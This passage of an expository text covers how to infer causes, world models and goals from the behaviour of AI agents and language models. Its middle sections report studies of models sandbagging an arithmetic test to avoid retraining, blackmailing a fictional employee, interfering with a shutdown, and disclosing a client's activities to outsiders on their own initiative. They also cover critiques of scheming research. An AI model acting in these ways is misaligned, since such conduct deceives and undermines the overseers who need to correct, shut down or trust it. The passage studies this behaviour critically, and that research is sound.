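T = an unknown function of F, R and chance

The operation do(R = left) replaces the second equation with R = left. The floor still depends on the coin, so about half of the runs have a sand floor and a pill on the left, a combination that never occurs in an ordinary run.

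For ordinary runs, the probability that the agent goes left when the pill is on the left is

P(T = left | R = left) = Σ P(T = left | F = f, R = left) · P(F = f | R = left)

where the sum covers both floors. A pill on the left always comes with grass, so grass has a weight of 1 and sand has a weight of 0. For the intervention, the adjustment formula gives

P(T = left | do(R = left)) = Σ P(T = left | F = f, R = left) · P(F = f)

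Each floor now has its overall weight, which is about one half.

The formula gives a different result under each explanation. In ordinary runs, agent A went left on grass with probability 0.996 and right on sand with probability 0.987, so it went left on sand with probability 0.013. If the agent follows only the floor, the formula gives 0.996 × ½ + 0.013 × ½, or about 0.50. If it follows the pill, the floor makes no difference and the formula gives 0.996 × ½ + 0.996 × ½ = 0.996.

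| What the experimenters did | Result | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only watched, pill on the left | Agent went left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Only watched, pill on the right | Agent went right | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| Set the pill on the left | Agent went left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| Set the pill on the right | Agent went right | 0.473 | 0.996 |
| Set the floor to grass | Agent went left | 0.996 | 0.515 |
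| Set the floor to sand | Agent went right | 0.987 | 0.497 |

When the experimenters set the pill, Agent A's two results average 0.50, as the floor explanation predicts. A slight excess of grass in the 1,000 simulated runs would explain the difference between the two results. Agent B went to the pill whatever the floor was.

The adjustment formula requires knowing how often the agent goes left when the pill is on the left and the floor is sand, but that combination never occurs in ordinary runs. If it had occurred occasionally, an analyst could have estimated the figure from the record without an experiment, though only by assuming that there was no other confounder. Moving the pill at random does not require that assumption, or even a suspicion about the floor, but it shows only that agent A is following something other than the pill. Déletang and colleagues could see the floor in their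 simple maze, and they warn that finding the confounder may be much harder elsewhere.

### Where an agent keeps its memory

In another maze, a tile at the start of a wide corridor tells the agent which way to turn at the far end. The agent can see only one tile around itself, so the cue is out of sight when it has to turn. Déletang and colleagues again tested two agents, and both turned the correct way in at least 97% of ordinary runs. An observer would naturally conclude that both remembered the cue.

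One of the agents had no internal memory. It moved to one side of the corridor as soon as it saw the cue and then followed the wall, so its position served as its memory. An observer could see that position, but might not be able to see the tape on which Ashby's calculator stored the past.

The experimenters tested for this by pushing each agent to the opposite wall partway along. The agent with internal memory still reached the correct end with probability 0.996. The other agent's probability fell to 0.107 after one cue and 0.004 after the other. If it had merely lost track of the cue and turned at random, its probability would have been about 0.5. The much lower figures suggest that it followed the new wall as reliably as it had followed the old one.

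Some interventions make one explanation more likely without ruling out the other. Déletang and colleagues also placed a red and a blue agent side by side. One chose a direction at random, and the other copied it in the same instant, with occasional errors. Watching them gave no information about which was the leader. When the experimenters forced red to step left and blue stepped right, the probability that blue was the leader rose from 0.5 to 0.823. A second, independent trial with the same result would raise it to about 0.96.

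The method needs a good list of hypotheses, because an experimenter who never considers whether the wall matters will not test it by pushing the agent away. It also works best when the experimenter can reset the system. Déletang and colleagues could rewind a run, change one thing and let it continue, which answers a counterfactual question directly. Without a reset, they had to predict what an agent would have done from the behaviour of similar agents, and the accuracy of that prediction depends on the agents really being similar.

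### Experiments on language models

These maze experiments were an early demonstration on very small systems, and their results had no estimates of uncertainty. Déletang and colleagues expected the method to work on language models too, although they thought the right hypotheses might be harder to find. More recent experiments support both views.

Aditya and Gerson, in *Why did my model do that?* (2026), investigated surprising behaviour by changing parts of the prompt. In one scenario, they asked Kimi K2.5, a Chinese language model, to improve a company's email asking investors for money. The company's files showed that its main customer was using the product for mass surveillance of an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model disclosed this to the investors in 65% of runs. It never did so when they replaced the surveillance with harmless content, so the disclosure depended on something about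 the surveillance.

Aditya and Gerson changed only the recipient of the email, and the rate of disclosure was 88% for the company's board, 29% for a reporter, 23% for a regulator and 11% for landlords. If an ethical objection to surveillance alone explained the disclosures, these rates should have been similar. They concluded that the model was protecting people with a financial stake. This is plausible, although a writer also has less reason to discuss customers in an email to a landlord. Ethics mattered too, because removing the ethical content reduced disclosure from 65% to 35%, about three times the effect of any other single change. When the model had to justify its edits, it mentioned protecting investors and obeying the law more often than ethics, so its explanations did not reliably show how much each cause mattered.

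The same scenario shows how changing one factor at a time can mislead. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden reduced disclosure only slightly, from 65% to 59%. After the researchers had removed several other reasons for disclosure, the same move reduced it from 19% to 3%. Those other reasons had been enough to produce the behaviour, which hid the effect of the country. A factor that makes little difference when changed alone may therefore still be a cause, so the tester has to try some changes in combination.

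Another scenario concerned sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. The model DeepSeek R1 read a file about the test and then had to answer ten easy arithmetic questions. According to the file, developers would not deploy a model that scored above 50% and would train it to lose its arithmetic ability. R1 scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs, which looks like self-preservation.

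Gerson and Aditya, in *How to design environments for understanding model motives* (2026), give a more mundane explanation. The prompt also said that the test's purpose was to determine whether the model could be deployed. A reader could take the two statements together as an instruction to score low, and R1 often did so in its reasoning, the text that many models write before they answer. When the researchers rewrote the material to rule out this interpretation, R1's sandbagging fell to 4.2%. Similar changes reduced sandbagging in OpenAI's o3 from 31.6% to zero.

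The researchers had first tried a simpler clarification, a sentence saying that they wanted to measure the model's maximum ability, but R1 still sandbagged in 35% of runs. Its reasoning mentioned the sentence but gave the file more weight. Like von Osten's small blinders, the added sentence did not fully change the factor it was meant to change. A tester who looked only at the scores might have wrongly dismissed confusion as the cause.

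The conclusion is firmer for R1 than for o3, whose full reasoning is not public. In the discussion of *Why did my model do that?*, a commenter disputed that confusion fully explained o3's behaviour, and the researchers conceded that they had stated the claim too strongly. One of the rewritten versions is also problematic because it labelled the consequences as a note for developers that models should ignore, which might weaken a self-preservation motive as well as clear up confusion.

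### Scheming and the ape-language studies

Explanations based on hidden motives matter a great deal in AI safety. Researchers call it "scheming" when an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers did not intend. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

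A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Researchers collected such moments without asking how often they would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace, who had hoped to show that his own chimpanzee, Nim, could learn language, recorded all of Nim's sessions and counted the signs. He found that trainers had unintentionally prompted Nim, much as questioners had prompted Hans. In his longest "sentence", of 16 signs, Nim begged repeatedly for an orange. Terrace's rival explanation was that the apes had learned to keep signing until they got a treat.

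Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute think scheming research has repeated these mistakes. They object to its reliance on striking anecdotes, its lack of a clear theory of what would count as scheming and its free use of words such as "pretend". Their criticism of its experimental controls is the most relevant to choosing between explanations. In one well-known study, models instructed to give wrong answers to questions on dangerous subjects did worse than models instructed to answer correctly, as anyone would expect if models follow instructions.

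In many experiments, a model receives two conflicting goals, one of which sounds sinister, and the researchers report that it sometimes pursues the sinister one. As a control, Summerfield and colleagues suggest giving a model equally contradictory instructions about which dessert to recommend. If it wavers just as often between the desserts, conflicting instructions are enough to explain the wavering.

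A researcher who had worked on several of the criticised studies largely accepted that a study of how likely a model is to misbehave proves almost nothing without controls, because anyone can produce a tendency by instructing a model to show it. But he pointed out that some studies test whether a model always follows certain rules, as its company hopes, and one violation shows that it doesn't, even in a contrived situation. He also defended describing models as having beliefs and desires. Summerfield and colleagues had compared a model to an actor whose roles reveal little about the person. The researcher replied that users mostly deal with one role, the assistant, so what that role "wants" matters whether or not there is anything behind it.

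In the best-known example, a model blackmails a fictional employee who is having an affair. This is good evidence that the model can produce blackmail, but poor evidence of how often it would do so in actual use or why. *Thought Branches* (2025) investigated why by removing a sentence from a model's written reasoning, letting the model continue from that point many times, and measuring how much its final decision changed. Removing sentences about self-preservation, such as one declaring that the model's survival came first, had almost no effect. Sentences about the affair's value as leverage, or about how to use it, seemed to matter more. This counts against the obvious reading of the transcripts, that the model blackmails to preserve itself, though a motive could influence a decision without appearing in the text.

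### Did the models resist being shut down?

The clearest dispute of this kind began with an experiment by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. Models worked through a series of maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would cause a shutdown. Some models, most often o3, interfered with the shutdown, and o3 sometimes did so even when told to allow it. Many readers took this as a sign of a survival instinct.

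The models had been told both to finish the maths and to accept the shutdown, and could not do both. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda tested whether the models resisted shutdown because they were unsure which instruction came first. If so, clarifying the priority should end the resistance, whereas raising the stakes should increase it if the models valued their own survival.

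The researchers ran each version 1,000 times on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted a run as compliant only if the model's next action was to ask for another problem, so a run failed if the model first tried to hand in its answers early.

| What the model was told | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message might appear, and it must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
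| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| To shut down only after it had handed in its answers | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 runs each. The increase from 7% to 100% is strong evidence that unclear priorities caused most of the resistance in this experiment. However, in addition to clearer priorities, the third version included an instruction to keep asking for problems, because the model had sometimes done nothing, believing that this was how to comply.

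The test with higher stakes is weaker evidence than it looks, because the instruction had already brought compliance to 100%, and a mild preference for survival could exist without lowering that figure. Raising the stakes in the version with 84% compliance would have been more sensitive, since compliance could have risen or fallen. Gemini may also not have treated the threat as real. In the non-compliant runs of the version with 84% compliance, its reasoning included the question of whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge 89% of the time. Any experiment of this kind is harder to interpret if the system can recognise that it is being tested.

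Palisade had meanwhile tried its own clearer instructions, which reduced the resistance but did not always eliminate it. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording in its own version of the experiment and found it less effective than the wording in the table. A Palisade researcher later replied that the "takes priority" instruction had not eliminated resistance in every model Palisade tested. He added that Palisade had never claimed to find a survival instinct, and he agreed with Nanda that the models were largely acting to complete their task. He thought the field's real difficulty was that someone who searches long enough can find a prompt that produces or removes almost any behaviour, so readers need to know how hard the researchers searched. He said Palisade had found the resistance on about its second attempt.

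The remaining disagreement is about what to call a drive to complete a task. A critic of the Google DeepMind study argued that resisting shutdown to finish the maths is what safety researchers have long feared. A system with almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on, and an explicit instruction may outweigh that reason only temporarily. Nanda distinguished this task-specific reasoning from a general tendency toward self-preservation, which training might produce and would operate even with no task at stake. He thought the results fitted the narrower explanation and neither supported nor excluded the general one.

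The version in which the shutdown came after the maths separates these two possibilities best, because by then the model had no task left to finish. Full compliance in that version counts against a strong general drive. It does not answer the critic, who would also expect compliance once the work is done. Nobody has explained why apparently similar instructions worked better with some models and wordings than with others. There are also formal limits to how much choices can reveal about goals.

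Results from one scenario may not carry over to another. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how often three models gave self-preserving answers to questions about replacing one AI system with another. Adding a sentence that said the new system was a further-trained version of the old one lowered the rate in all three models, from 77% to 68%, from 33% to 17% and from 55% to 37%. A model might respond this way because it identifies with its successor, or because it judges a modified version of a proven system to be a safer choice. Telling the models that they were being assessed for self-preservation lowered the rate by 13.5 percentage points in one and slightly raised it in the other two.

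### A procedure

Suppose the hospital's tester finds that the rota system gives younger nurses 12% more free weekends than older ones. The design of the invented wards already rules out differences in skill, seniority or requests as the cause.

1. List the rival explanations, including the dull ones. The system may be using the dates of birth. It may be guessing ages from first names, since a Dorothy is probably older than a Chloe. Or it may assign weekend shifts from the top of the staff list, which the tester happened to sort with the oldest first.

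2. Find changes for which the explanations predict different results. Here each explanation predicts that the extra weekends will move to the other group of nurses after one change and stay where they are after the others.

| Change | If dates of birth matter | If names matter | If list order matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange the two groups' dates of birth | Moves | Stays | Stays |
| Exchange their first names | Stays | Moves | Stays |
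| Reverse the list | Stays | Stays | Moves |

3. Vary only that factor. The tester should use the same wards each time, start every run from the same state and keep the rest of the request identical, word for word. A change that ought to make no difference, such as new employee numbers, shows how much the results vary anyway. The tester should also check that the change took effect, for example by asking for a list of the nurses' ages in a separate copy of the conversation.

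4. State beforehand what would count against each explanation. The tester might decide that if the original younger group still has at least 9% more free weekends after the dates of birth are exchanged, the dates are not the main cause. Without such a rule, it is easy to find a reason why any result fits the favoured explanation.

5. Try the changes in combination. If the system uses both names and dates of birth, exchanging one of them gives it conflicting information, and the gap may shrink without moving. Exchanging both should move it.

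If none of the changes, alone or in combination, affects the gap, the cause is probably something the tester left off the list.

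## Inferring world models and goals from choices

Changing one factor at a time can show that a rota system responds to dates of birth, but it does not reveal the system's goals or the results it predicts from its actions. An observer can infer these only by adding assumptions to the record of behaviour.

Suppose a woman leaves home with an umbrella under a clear sky. A neighbour who knows she wants to stay dry can infer that she expects rain, and one who knows she has just heard a forecast of rain can infer that she wants to stay dry. Someone who knows neither cannot rule out that she is returning a borrowed umbrella.

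The example involves an agent's behaviour, its goals and its model of the world. An observer who knows two of these can try to infer the third. Researchers already had methods for inferring behaviour and goals, and *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) added one for inferring world models.

| What the observer knows | What the observer infers | Method |
|---|---|---|
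| Goal and world model | Behaviour | Planning |
| Behaviour and world model | Goal | Inverse reinforcement learning |
| Behaviour and goal | World model | Either-or questions (Richens and colleagues) |

### The good regulator theorem

The best-known earlier attempt to infer a world model from behaviour came from cybernetics. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) argued that anything that controls a system both successfully and simply must model it. They thought the brain would therefore have to learn by forming models of its environment.

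In their set-up, a regulator takes an action in response to the state of a system, and the state and the action together fix an outcome. A hunter shooting at a pheasant, for example, has to adjust to the bird's angle and the wind. Conant and Ashby measured success by the entropy of the outcomes,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and it rises as the outcomes become more varied. The best regulators are those with the lowest entropy.

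To prove this, suppose that a regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same state, and that these have different outcomes. Shifting a little probability towards the more common outcome would lower the entropy, so this regulator is not one of the best. All the actions that a best regulator takes in a given state must therefore have the same outcome, and it could drop all but one of them and do just as well. So the simplest of the best regulators has exactly one action for each state of the system. Conant and Ashby called this mapping from states to actions a model.

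The title overstates the result. Conant and Ashby noted that other regulators can be equally successful without being models, and described these as unnecessarily complex. A more serious weakness is that "model" is defined so loosely that, as Richens and colleagues point out, the mapping could assign the same action to every state. If a heater with its own cut-out keeps a room at 20°C whatever the weather, the best regulator is someone who leaves it on, and by this definition that person's behaviour is a model of the weather. *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (Thobani, 2024) likewise objects that the definition covers systems that use no internal model. The measure of success is also odd, because entropy is the same for a hunter who always misses as for one who always hits.

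In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues proved a theorem that does hold for every good regulator, but they had to change what "model" means. Suppose a thermostat and a room, started in suitable states, stay within a comfortable range for ever. An observer lists every combination of thermostat state and room state that can occur, and interprets each thermostat state as a belief that the room is in one of the states paired with it. Whenever the thermostat acts and takes a new reading, its new belief includes every room state that the old belief and the reading leave possible. The beliefs therefore change as a careful reasoner's would, except that they may discard information.

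A doorstop also satisfies this theorem. It has only one state, so the belief attributed to it is always that things are within the acceptable range. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. They conclude that a model of this kind belongs to the observer as much as to the system, although the patterns that make the interpretation possible are real. Testing whether an agent has learned something about its environment requires a stronger result.

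### Asking an agent either-or questions

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind start from an agent's competence, which a tester can measure. They consider an environment with a finite number of states, where the agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. Each action in each state has a fixed probability of leading to each next state. They define a world model as a set of estimates of these probabilities.

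The agent receives goals built from simple steps, such as reaching a certain state at the next moment or eventually. A sequence of n steps has depth n, and a tester can join several sequences with "or". An agent has a failure rate of d at depth n if, for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least (1 − d) times the best chance any agent could have. For example, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must have at least a 54% chance of success on a goal where the best possible chance is 60%. The definition doesn't depend on how the agent works or whether its preferences are rational.

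Suppose a hospital has a delivery robot and a stiff door that opens on 70% of pushes. The tester does not know this figure but can give the robot this goal: "Either turn left now, then push the door ten times and have it open at most k times, or turn right now, then push it ten times and have it open more than k times." The turns serve only to show which option the robot has chosen. Since the robot cannot influence the door, it does best by choosing the more likely result.

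| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left |

As the tester raises k, the robot switches from right to left at 7, so the tester estimates the probability as 7/10. This estimate is imprecise, because a door that opened on 72% of pushes would produce the same result.

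An imperfect robot can choose the less likely option. With a failure rate of 0.1, it can do so only if that option is at least 90% as likely as the other. The options are not that close in any row of the table, so the robot still switches at 7. With a failure rate of 0.5, the robot could switch at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8.

### How large the error can be

Richens and colleagues prove that, for an action that leads to a given next state with true probability P, the error of the estimate is at most

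√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)))

The bound follows from k, the number of openings at which the robot switches. The chance of at most k openings and the chance of at least k openings must both be at least (1 − d)/(2 − d), or 47% for a failure rate d of 0.1. By a standard inequality, the chance that a count lies t or more standard deviations above its average is at most 1/(1 + t²), and the same limit applies below the average. So k lies within √(1/(1 − d)) standard deviations of the average number of openings. The share of N pushes that open the door has a standard deviation of √(P(1 − P)/N). Each push takes two steps of the goal, one to reach the door and push it and one for the result, and the first turn adds another, so the depth is n = 2N + 1. Substituting (n − 1)/2 for N gives the bound.

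For P = 0.5, n = 100 and d = 0.1, the fraction is 0.5/89.1, or about 0.0056, and the error is at most about 0.075. The tester's estimate for a door that opens half the time would therefore be between about 0.425 and 0.575. At a depth of 1,000, the error would be at most about 0.024. With long enough goals, the estimate can be just as accurate for an agent that usually fails. If an agent maintained a failure rate of 0.9 to a depth of about 900, the error would still be at most about 0.075.

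For rare events, however, the bound can exceed the probability itself. If the door jams on one push in 1,000, the bound for n = 100 and d = 0.1 is 0.0047, nearly five times the probability of a jam. A competent agent may therefore have learned nothing about the jamming.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement and then recovered a world model from each agent's choices alone. With questions of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the least-trained agents to 0.034 for the best-trained. For the best-trained agents, the error fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.031 at depth 600. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them, yet the average errors were still low.

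The experiment is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the agents planned using an explicit world model built from their training data. The method recovered this model well without access to it. The theorem also addresses agents designed without a model, which are the interesting case, but the experiment did not test the method on them.

### When choices reveal nothing

An agent that pursues only immediate goals need not have a world model. If every goal ends at the next step, the robot only has to know that pushing is more likely to open the door than knocking. It would make the same choice whether the chances were 90% and 80% or 9% and 8%. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect choices of this kind put no limits on any of the probabilities. Whatever the agent chooses, its choices would also be perfect in a world where all actions had the same effects, whatever the probabilities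 of those effects.

Choices can also be uninformative if the agent acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that use chance, provided their failure rate is below one half. An agent that chooses between the two options by tossing a coin can always get at least half the best possible success rate, so at a failure rate of one half its choices may contain no information. The error bound is also looser for agents that use chance. For a door that opens half the time, with 50 pushes and a failure rate of 0.1, the error could be as much as 0.12.

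Cifuentes also found that the questions can be much simpler. The tester can offer a choice between several openings in a row and several failures in a row. When P is 0.7, a perfect robot prefers three openings (a 34% chance) to one failure (30%), but one failure to four openings (24%). From these two answers alone, the tester can infer that P is between 0.68 and 0.73.

The theorem also extends to agents that cannot fully observe their environment. Surprisingly, it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. There is no time limit, so after its first move the robot can wander at random and will eventually push the door often enough. It could achieve the goal without ever detecting this. It needs intelligence only at the start, to compare two probabilities. Cifuentes notes that the result can fail if the goals refer to what the agent observes rather than to the true states, and might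 fail if slow success counted for less.

### What "contains" means

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens and colleagues prove that the probabilities can be worked out from the agent's choices. They do not claim, as the title could suggest, that such agents store a description of the world and consult it. They say explicitly that the result does not show that the agent uses the probabilities to plan, or reveal what it knows in any deeper sense. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, October 2026) still described the concept as loosely defined, with uses ranging from video generators to ordinary policies.

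The result is nevertheless more than an observer's interpretation. Economists and statisticians have long known how to fit beliefs and desires to any sufficiently consistent set of choices, but the fitted beliefs may have nothing to do with the real world. Here, however, the either-or questions recover the true probabilities. The tester's questions do not contain the 70% figure, so the information must come from the robot. An agent that knew nothing about the door could keep choosing correctly only by luck.

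A table listing the right first move for each question would also pass, although no entry would be a probability or a prediction. An agent that is competent at every goal could not rely on such a table, because the number of possible goals grows so fast with depth that no computer could store the answers. An agent of practical size would have to compute them from something more compact. But the proof uses only about n goals for each probability, and a short table could cover those. The theorem therefore establishes that the information is present. The case for a compact, usable model rests on the much wider competence that the definition assumes, which a tester would have to demonstrate separately.

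The method can also reveal mistaken beliefs. If the tester assumes that the robot acts consistently on its own estimates, not that it succeeds in the real world, the tester can recover those estimates from the same questions. A robot that switched at 9 would be acting as if the door opened on about 90% of pushes. But the robot could equally have known the correct figure and preferred turning right. The tester can identify a belief this way only if the robot is pursuing the goal it was given.

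An agent needs more knowledge to keep succeeding when its environment changes than to succeed in a fixed one. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, in *Robust agents contain causal world models*, concerns agents that can handle such changes. *Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates the difference with a thermostat, which reaches its temperature only while the mechanisms around it stay the same. Suppose a ward's call light and buzzer always come on together. A robot can pursue many goals there without knowing which one triggers the other, but it needs to know if someone may disconnect one of them.

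### Why a network can succeed with an incoherent map

The network that Vafa and colleagues trained on taxi routes usually found the shortest way across Manhattan, but its choices implied an incoherent map. This is consistent with the theorem, because the network cannot have met the theorem's conditions. A given turn at a given corner always leads to the same street, so every probability is 0 or 1 and the error bound is zero. The choices of any agent that met the conditions in Manhattan would therefore imply a perfect map.

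The network had learned one kind of goal, reaching a destination by a sensible route, whereas the theorem assumes competence at every goal up to a certain depth, including driving a taxi round the same block 50 times. The network's narrow competence would also explain why a few forced detours ruined so many of its routes.

A world model can also be accurate on average but incoherent. A street map, for example, can be right almost everywhere and still include a few impossible junctions. A tester therefore cannot use the theorem to conclude that a model's world model is sound without first showing that the model succeeds at strange tasks as well as ordinary ones.

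### From choices to goals

Economists worked on the opposite inference, from behaviour to goals, long before computer scientists did. In the theory of revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson developed from the 1930s, a shopper who buys tea when coffee costs no more reveals a preference for tea. The theory does not rely on the shopper's feelings, but it assumes that the shopper has noticed the coffee and is choosing sensibly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, accept this as an approximation that often works, but add that people who fail to achieve something within their reach did not necessarily want to fail.

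Inverse reinforcement learning extends the idea to sequences of actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward function specifies the reward for each action in each state, and a program learns to collect as much reward as it can. The inverse method starts with the actions and searches for a reward function that would explain them. Engineers would like to use it to teach machines what people want, because a machine that only copied a person's actions could not do better than the person and might not act appropriately in a new place.

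Most versions allow for some random error by assuming that better actions are more likely but not certain. In a common version, the ratio of the probabilities of two actions is

P(A) / P(B) = e^(V(A) − V(B))

where V is the value of each action to the person. If a nurse takes the short corridor on 88% of trips and the long one on 12%, the short corridor is worth ln(88/12), or about 2 units, more. The method works badly if the errors are systematic. If a misleading sign sends the nurse down the long corridor every day, the method concludes that the nurse likes the long corridor.

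### The player who always loses

To allow for systematic errors, an observer has to infer both what an agent wants and how it acts on those wants. Armstrong and Mindermann represent these as a reward function, R, and a planner, p, which turns the reward function into behaviour, including any mistakes. The observer sees only the behaviour, p(R).

Suppose Marta loses every game at her chess club. In a typical game she takes a pawn with her queen and immediately loses the queen to a bishop. Each of the following pairs could explain all her moves.

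| What Marta wants | How Marta chooses |
|---|---|
| To win | Looks one move ahead and takes whatever she can |
| To lose | Looks far ahead and finds a quick way to lose |
| To lose | Looks one move ahead and picks the move that serves this aim worst |
| To make exactly the moves she makes | Takes whatever gives the most reward at once |
| Nothing | Makes these moves whatever the reward |

The club could test Marta with a position in which she can give checkmate at once. If she does, she is not a skilful player trying to lose. But she would also give checkmate if she wanted to lose and always pursued that aim as badly as she could. In every possible position, she would then make the same choices as a weak player who wants to win, so the club could not tell the two apart by watching more games. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, with no restriction on the planner, for any reward function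 and any behaviour there is a planner that makes them compatible.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a preference for simple explanations does not rule out the alternatives to the first one. Most people would expect it to, and would reject those alternatives as contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits has to determine all of Marta's moves, so its program cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the moves. The explanation that she wants nothing consists of that program plus a brief instruction to ignore the reward, which makes it one of the shortest possible. The explanation that she wants exactly the moves she makes is almost as short. Reversing both the goal and the planner in the sensible explanation takes only two minus signs, so the explanation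 that she wants to lose is about as simple as the explanation that she wants to win.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify which of Marta's moves were mistakes and how bad they were, and the moves do not contain this information. As evidence, they cite experiments in which people disagreed about which choice in a gamble was rational, and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. The result also depends on the programming language, because someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. They assume a language in which basic operations such as negation are short, which seems fair.

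*It is perfectly valid for programmers to use their own assumptions*, a comment on the LessWrong forum, considers a chess program that searches for the move with the highest score. If a programmer reverses the sign of every score and makes the program search for the lowest, it plays exactly as before. The two versions could be regarded as two notations for one program, which would make the question of what it "really" wants empty. For Marta the difference matters, because someone who wants to help her should offer lessons if she wants to win but not if she wants to lose.

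Even a complete description of an agent may not determine what it wants. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong describes an agent that keeps pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then keeps pressing another. The agent's whole program is known, but it is consistent with three different goals. The agent might want to press the first button, in which case the switch interferes with that goal. It might want to press the second and need the switch to correct it, or it might want to press whichever button the switch indicates.

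### Assumptions that narrow the choice

People regularly infer one another's goals and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann do not consider the task hopeless. They conclude that people share assumptions about what others want and what counts as a mistake, and that these assumptions do not come from observation alone. In Marta's case, an observer might assume that people who pay to enter tournaments usually want to win, or that a player who groans after a move thinks it was a mistake. An observer who relies on such assumptions should state them, because the conclusion may be wrong if they are.

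Observing an agent in varied environments helps identify its goals if the agent chooses well. A nurse who takes a short corridor with windows may like short walks or may like windows. Watching the same nurse in a building where the long corridor has the windows would separate these explanations. The computer scientists Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 that perfect choices in a wide enough range of environments determine the reward function, apart from its scale and zero point. Similarly, Richens and colleagues need choices under many goals to determine the world model. Variety does not solve Marta's problem, because a perverse planner could explain her choices in every environment.

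Once an observer has assumed how an agent chooses, they can determine exactly what remains uncertain about its goal. A goal is partially identifiable if the evidence narrows it to a set of reward functions but not to a single one. Joar Skalse and colleagues have worked out these sets for several kinds of evidence, and Skalse and Abate give a fuller treatment in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

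Some of the remaining uncertainty is harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, changes no choice between plans. Other differences matter only if the world changes. Suppose one robot gets 7 points each time it pushes the stiff door, and another gets 10 points each time the door opens. If a push has a 70% chance of opening the door, both average 7 points a push and would behave identically. If someone repairs the door so that it always opens, a push becomes worth 10 points to the second robot but is still worth 7 to the first, so they might choose differently between pushing the door and doing something else.

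The assumption about how the agent chooses may be wrong. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate note that the standard assumptions are wrong in most applications, and investigate which errors still allow a sound inference. In the corridor example, an observer who misjudged how randomly the nurse behaves would get the size of the preference wrong but still rank the corridors correctly, while one who did not know about the misleading sign would rank them incorrectly.

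### Measuring goals in language models

Marta's case would be easier if the club could measure her skill separately from her wish to win. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) applies this idea to AI. It defines goal-directedness as a model's willingness to use its capabilities to pursue a given goal, and compares how well the model does on a combined task with how well its separately measured abilities would allow it to do. Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from blocks, using a ruler that gives slightly different readings each time. If separate tests show that it can average ten readings, but it stops after two when building the tower, its poor result is not due to a lack of ability. Most of the Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI models tested were not fully goal-directed in this sense.

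This removes some of the ambiguity but assumes that the model does its best in the separate tests. A model that held back in both would appear less capable and more goal-directed than it was. The measure also takes the goal from the instructions, so it cannot show what other goal, if any, the model was pursuing. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) takes the more sceptical position that goal-directedness depends on the observer.

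Other studies infer preferences from choices, as economists do. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) estimates a model's willingness to pay from choices between options that differ in price and in features such as a harbour view. If adding a view makes the model favour an option as much as cutting its price by $30 does, the view is worth $30 to the model. This figure summarises the model's choices, but it means little if slightly rewording the questions changes it. When the researchers reworded the questions, the estimates for some models were fairly stable. They were less stable for GPT-4o, which in one run placed almost no value on floor level, and least stable for Llama, a model from Meta.

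A forced choice can also create the appearance of a preference, because a model with no preference must still pick A or B and may pick A because it comes first. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which compares the preferences that models state with those they reveal in choices, therefore also allows the answers "equal" and "depends". It excludes these answers when ranking a model's preferences and reports their frequency separately. A ranking deserves much less weight if the model usually answered "depends" than if it nearly always chose an option.

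Models' choices seem to change less under rewording when the stakes are clear. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on medical dilemmas. For each case, the researchers rewrote only the phrases that expressed a value, at five levels of intensity, and ran each version ten times. On average, fewer than 9% of decisions differed from the model's usual one. Repeating the original wording changed 3% of decisions, and chance could explain the difference between the two rates. The researchers also included a control that reversed the meaning, for example by having the patient prefer the other treatment, because a model that ignored the patient altogether would also seem consistent under rewording.

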